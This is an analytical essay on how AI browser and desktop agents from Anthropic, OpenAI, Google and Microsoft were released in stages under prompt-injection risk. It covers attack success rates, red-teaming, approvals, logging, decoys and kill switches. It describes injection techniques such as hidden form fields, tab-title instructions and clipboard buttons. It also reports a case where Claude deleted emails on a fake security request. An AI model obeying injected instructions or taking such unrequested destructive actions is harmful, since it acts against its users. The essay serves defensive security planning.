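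### Anthropic's browser extension

In August 2025, Anthropic began letting 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan use a browser extension through which Claude could read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports the tests behind that decision, which covered 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios. Claude worked in an "autonomous mode" with few approvals. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In one successful attack, an email about "mailbox hygiene" claimed that the security team wanted messages deleted, and Claude deleted them without asking. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as invisible form fields and instructions in a tab's title, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero.

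Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate". That seems right for a general release, but the objection is weaker against a pilot of this size, because Anthropic limited the exposure in other ways. Users normally had to approve purchases, publishing and the sharing of personal data, and Claude couldn't open financial sites. Anthropic also looked for testers without safety-critical or sensitive set-ups. A more telling criticism is that Anthropic wanted rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release but named no figure, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had met its own condition.

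In November 2025, Anthropic released a new version and tested it against an adaptive attacker that combined many known techniques. By August 2026, the extension was available on every paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the original test succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without the extra filters. Although this result would have met a release condition of zero successes, Anthropic retired the test and had professional red-teamers supply stronger attacks. Of those that reached the model, 3.8 per cent succeeded against Opus 5 before any extra safeguards were applied.

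The stronger test also shows that earlier users were more exposed. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, 16.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked those successful attacks by hand and found that all were of low severity.

With the general release, Anthropic opened the feature to more people and gave Claude broader permissions. Claude can now approve its own actions if a classifier rates them safe and in line with the request, though users can switch back to approving each one. Anthropic had tested the classifier, but most people who joined after the pilot don't have the protection of the user approvals required then. Anthropic has also relaxed its rule on financial sites. By November 2026, Claude could open them after asking permission,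 according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

### Browser agents from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI started with a much larger group, releasing Atlas worldwide in October 2025 to Mac users on free and paid plans. The riskier part, an agent mode that acts on web pages, was a preview for paying Plus, Pro and Business users, and large organisations got Atlas only if an administrator enabled it. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported that several people had posted working injections, including one that used buttons with hidden "copy to clipboard" actions. OpenAI already offered some ways to narrow the agent's permissions, such as a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts.

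OpenAI then relied heavily on finding and fixing attacks after release. It trained a language model to attack the agent. While revising each payload, this attacker could read the reasoning of a simulated copy of the agent. In December 2025, after the attacker had found a new class of attacks, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a model trained to resist them. This process seems useful because outside attackers can't read the agent's private reasoning, which puts them at a disadvantage. But OpenAI didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

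OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about a month's notice that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI moved its functions to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, treats this as a change of strategy, and OpenAI's notice doesn't link it to prompt injection. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* advises companies to carry out a security review and to limit the replacement to the accounts and pages each task needs. This is sound advice, because an organisation that had tested Atlas hadn't tested the tools that replaced it.

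Google published the security design for Chrome's AI agent before most people could use the agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an agent that may read from one set of websites and act on another, smaller set. A separate model, which doesn't see the web pages' content, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. The agent asks the user before it signs in with a saved password, opens a banking or medical site, or completes a purchase. But the first version had only one list of sites, on which the agent could both read and act, so a customer who relied on the full description would have overestimated the protection.

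Google then widened the group in steps. It offered the agent, called auto browse, as a preview to subscribers on its two most expensive plans. Jacobs, in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*, reports limits of 20 tasks a day on one plan and 200 on the other. These caps also limit how many hostile pages one person's agent can encounter. Android users got the feature in May 2026. Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, reports that Google opened it in October to subscribers on those two plans in India. According to McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, Google added a cheaper plan in December, but only in the United States and India. That plan is sold in more than 160 countries and territories.

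Users in India in October still had to approve sensitive actions, as the first subscribers had. Of the browser releases, Google's therefore comes closest to adding users without changing permissions. It is unclear whether security evidence decided the pace, because Google has published neither its conditions nor its attack rate. It may have released the feature by price and country to manage computing costs or comply with local law. Google's public statements vary in confidence. Parker writes that the aim is to make attacks "difficult and costly", whereas Google Cloud tells business customers that the checking model "vetoes the action instantly" if an injection tries to hijack the agent.

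### Agents in Windows

Microsoft's caution with Windows agents followed embarrassing problems with Recall, a feature announced in 2024 that regularly saves images of a user's screen so that the user can search past activity. Security researchers showed that other programs on the computer could read the stored records. Microsoft delayed the release and moved Recall to its volunteer testing programme. Recall's main flaw was poor protection of stored data, which attackers could exploit without planting instructions. The case is relevant to staged release because people outside the company found a basic design fault just before the planned public release. *Microsoft tries to head off the “novel security risks” of Windows 11* suggests that Microsoft learned from the "botched rollout", pointing to its later use of an off switch and detailed warnings.

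Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) announced Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in a user's programs and works on local files. Microsoft offered it first to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions of Windows. The agent has its own account and desktop, so Windows can apply narrower permissions to it and record its actions separately from the user's.

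Microsoft also changed the permissions during the preview. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), switching on the feature initially gave agents read and write access to six common folders, including Documents and Pictures, if they needed it. From December 2025, newer preview versions asked for consent by default and let the user decide on access for each agent separately. This is a good use of a preview, since Microsoft narrowed a broad permission before most people had the feature. Only an administrator can switch the feature on, but a remaining weakness is that doing so enables it for everyone who uses that computer.

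A related feature that lets people start agents from the Windows taskbar reached Microsoft's Release Preview channel in April 2026. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026) reports that the feature is optional and does not turn on automatically. In June, Microsoft still labelled the setting for agent accounts and workspaces a preview. In October, it presented agents as central to Windows but acknowledged that they "raise the bar for compute, security, and control".

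### Monitoring and shut-off

A stage produces evidence only if someone records what happens. For the email assistant, the log should contain each tool call, the source of the text the model had just read, and every request for approval with the user's answer. It should also record how long the user took to answer, because a person who approves a long message in one second probably hasn't read it. David C recommends that developers know what normal use looks like, and they can conveniently learn this during the staff stage. If staff assistants almost never search for "payroll" while summarising new mail, the company can set an alert for such searches before volunteers join.

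With each volunteer's agreement, the company can also put a marked decoy record like the red team's in their mailbox and set an alarm to go off if the record's code appears in an outgoing message. This catches thefts that leave the user with a normal-looking answer, as long as the stolen data includes the decoy.

Logs are also a risk because they contain private mail. The company should restrict access to them, delete full text after a set period and tell users what it keeps. It also needs to prevent attackers from editing the logs. Microsoft wants Windows to be able to verify agents' activity through a log that shows any tampering.

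Users can do some of the monitoring, but less than vendors suggest. Chrome's agent lists its steps as it works, and the user can pause or stop it at any time. But people use such an agent so that they can do something else, and Jacobs notes that it alerts them when it has finished or needs permission. They therefore may not be watching when the agent does something they would want to stop.

The user, the customer's administrator and the vendor's security staff each need an off switch. The vendor's switch should work from its own servers, without waiting for customers to install an update. For the email assistant, the vendor's switch has to remove the sending tool, cancel messages waiting to go out and withdraw the assistant's access to mailboxes. If the assistant has a memory, staff must also delete any notes saved since the attack began.

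The company should decide in advance when to use the switch. One confirmed theft might justify removing the sending tool from everyone within 15 minutes, while a sudden rise in failed tool calls might justify removing it only from the affected accounts. Because the versions are separate, the company can go back from sending to drafting without removing the whole assistant, which security staff will find a much easier decision than a complete shutdown.

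Developers still need to fix a vulnerability after switching off the affected tool. OpenAI can retrain its agent and Chrome can update itself quickly, but removing a tool is faster. Neither measure can retrieve a stolen file.

### Official guidance on adoption

The British guidance in David C's post follows ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. David C sorts the relevant steps into awareness, secure design, making attacks harder, and monitoring, which fit the seven stages fairly easily. Awareness belongs before the design review, because many developers have never studied prompt injection and not every course on building AI systems covers it. The people who own the risk also need to know that no product will remove it; otherwise, their approval of a general release means little. During secure design, developers decide which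 tools should exist at all. Monitoring starts with the first test and continues as long as the product is in use.

David C doesn't prescribe the size of a pilot, its length or an acceptable success rate. That is reasonable, because the right figures for a summarising tool and a payment tool are very different. But each organisation must then choose its own conditions, and a company under pressure can choose easy ones. The guidance is firmest on whether to release a feature at all, which is where a staged process is most likely to go wrong. David C accepts that some systems may not suit a language model, so design reviewers must be able to reject a feature, not just decide when to release it.

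Organisations that buy an agent can stage its adoption themselves. An administrator can leave Claude's extension off, then allow a few people to use it on a short list of approved sites. The extension is off by default for organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. After an owner enables it, Claude still can't open any site until the owner allows some. Other organisations could also start with no access and add sites one at a time, each with a reason.

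### Objections to staging

Pilots are bad at finding targeted attackers. Suppose one user in 10,000 is the target of a tailored attack each year. Among 1,000 volunteers over three months, the expected number of such attacks is

$$1{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.025.$$

There is about a 97.5 per cent chance that no attack will succeed during the pilot, even if the product can't stop any attack. Volunteers are also likely to be more careful than later users, and attackers have little reason to study a product that hardly anyone has. Atlas drew public attacks within days partly because so many people could download it.

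This is a strong objection to treating a pilot without incidents as proof of safety. A pilot does give good evidence about false alarms, the tasks people attempt and how carefully they read approval requests, but the red team has to play the attackers. During the pilot, it can send harmless payloads at unannounced times to volunteers who have agreed to receive them. This would also measure approval rates, which the company has only guessed. Bounties can bring in outsiders. Google offers up to $20,000 for serious breaches of the Chrome agent's security boundaries. Google's own automated tests prioritize attacks that could reach many people, such as those in adverts and social media posts. That makes sense for a browser, but it leaves more of the tailored attacks for others to find.

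Delaying a release leaves people without a useful tool, and some will turn to a less careful competitor's. Anthropic made a similar argument for starting its pilot, noting that other browser agents were already appearing. How much customers lose depends on what the company holds back. If a firm lets its assistant read messages in September but not send them until the following spring, customers go without one function for some months, but drafting still saves them most of the time. Waiting is harder to defend when it produces no evidence. If a pilot has run for six months and nobody is testing it with attacks, reading its logs or changing the product, the company should either end the pilot or move to the next stage.

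The last objection is that words like "preview" and "experimental" shift risk to users. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* reports that Microsoft tells people to enable its agent features only "if you understand the security implications". Few people could understand them, and even a specialist who knew that 11.2 per cent of attacks succeeded in a test would have trouble using that figure to decide whether to enable the features on a home computer. Keeping a feature off by default protects only the people who never switch it on.

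A release label such as "beta" matters less than the conditions attached to it. Anthropic announced that its extension was generally available, yet its safety guide still called the Chrome version a beta in November 2026. The guide also states, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude". It strongly advises against using the extension on work accounts with sensitive company data, but Anthropic's release announcement recommends it for internal dashboards and vendor portals, so users who follow the announcement may be going against the guide.

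A preview is fairer to volunteers if the company shares the risk. It can withhold the most dangerous tools, cap the number of tasks and monitor the logs more closely than it will later. It can also promise to tell volunteers about any attack that reaches them and to cover their direct losses. If a company is unwilling to cover those losses for 1,000 volunteers, it should probably not offer the same feature to a million customers.
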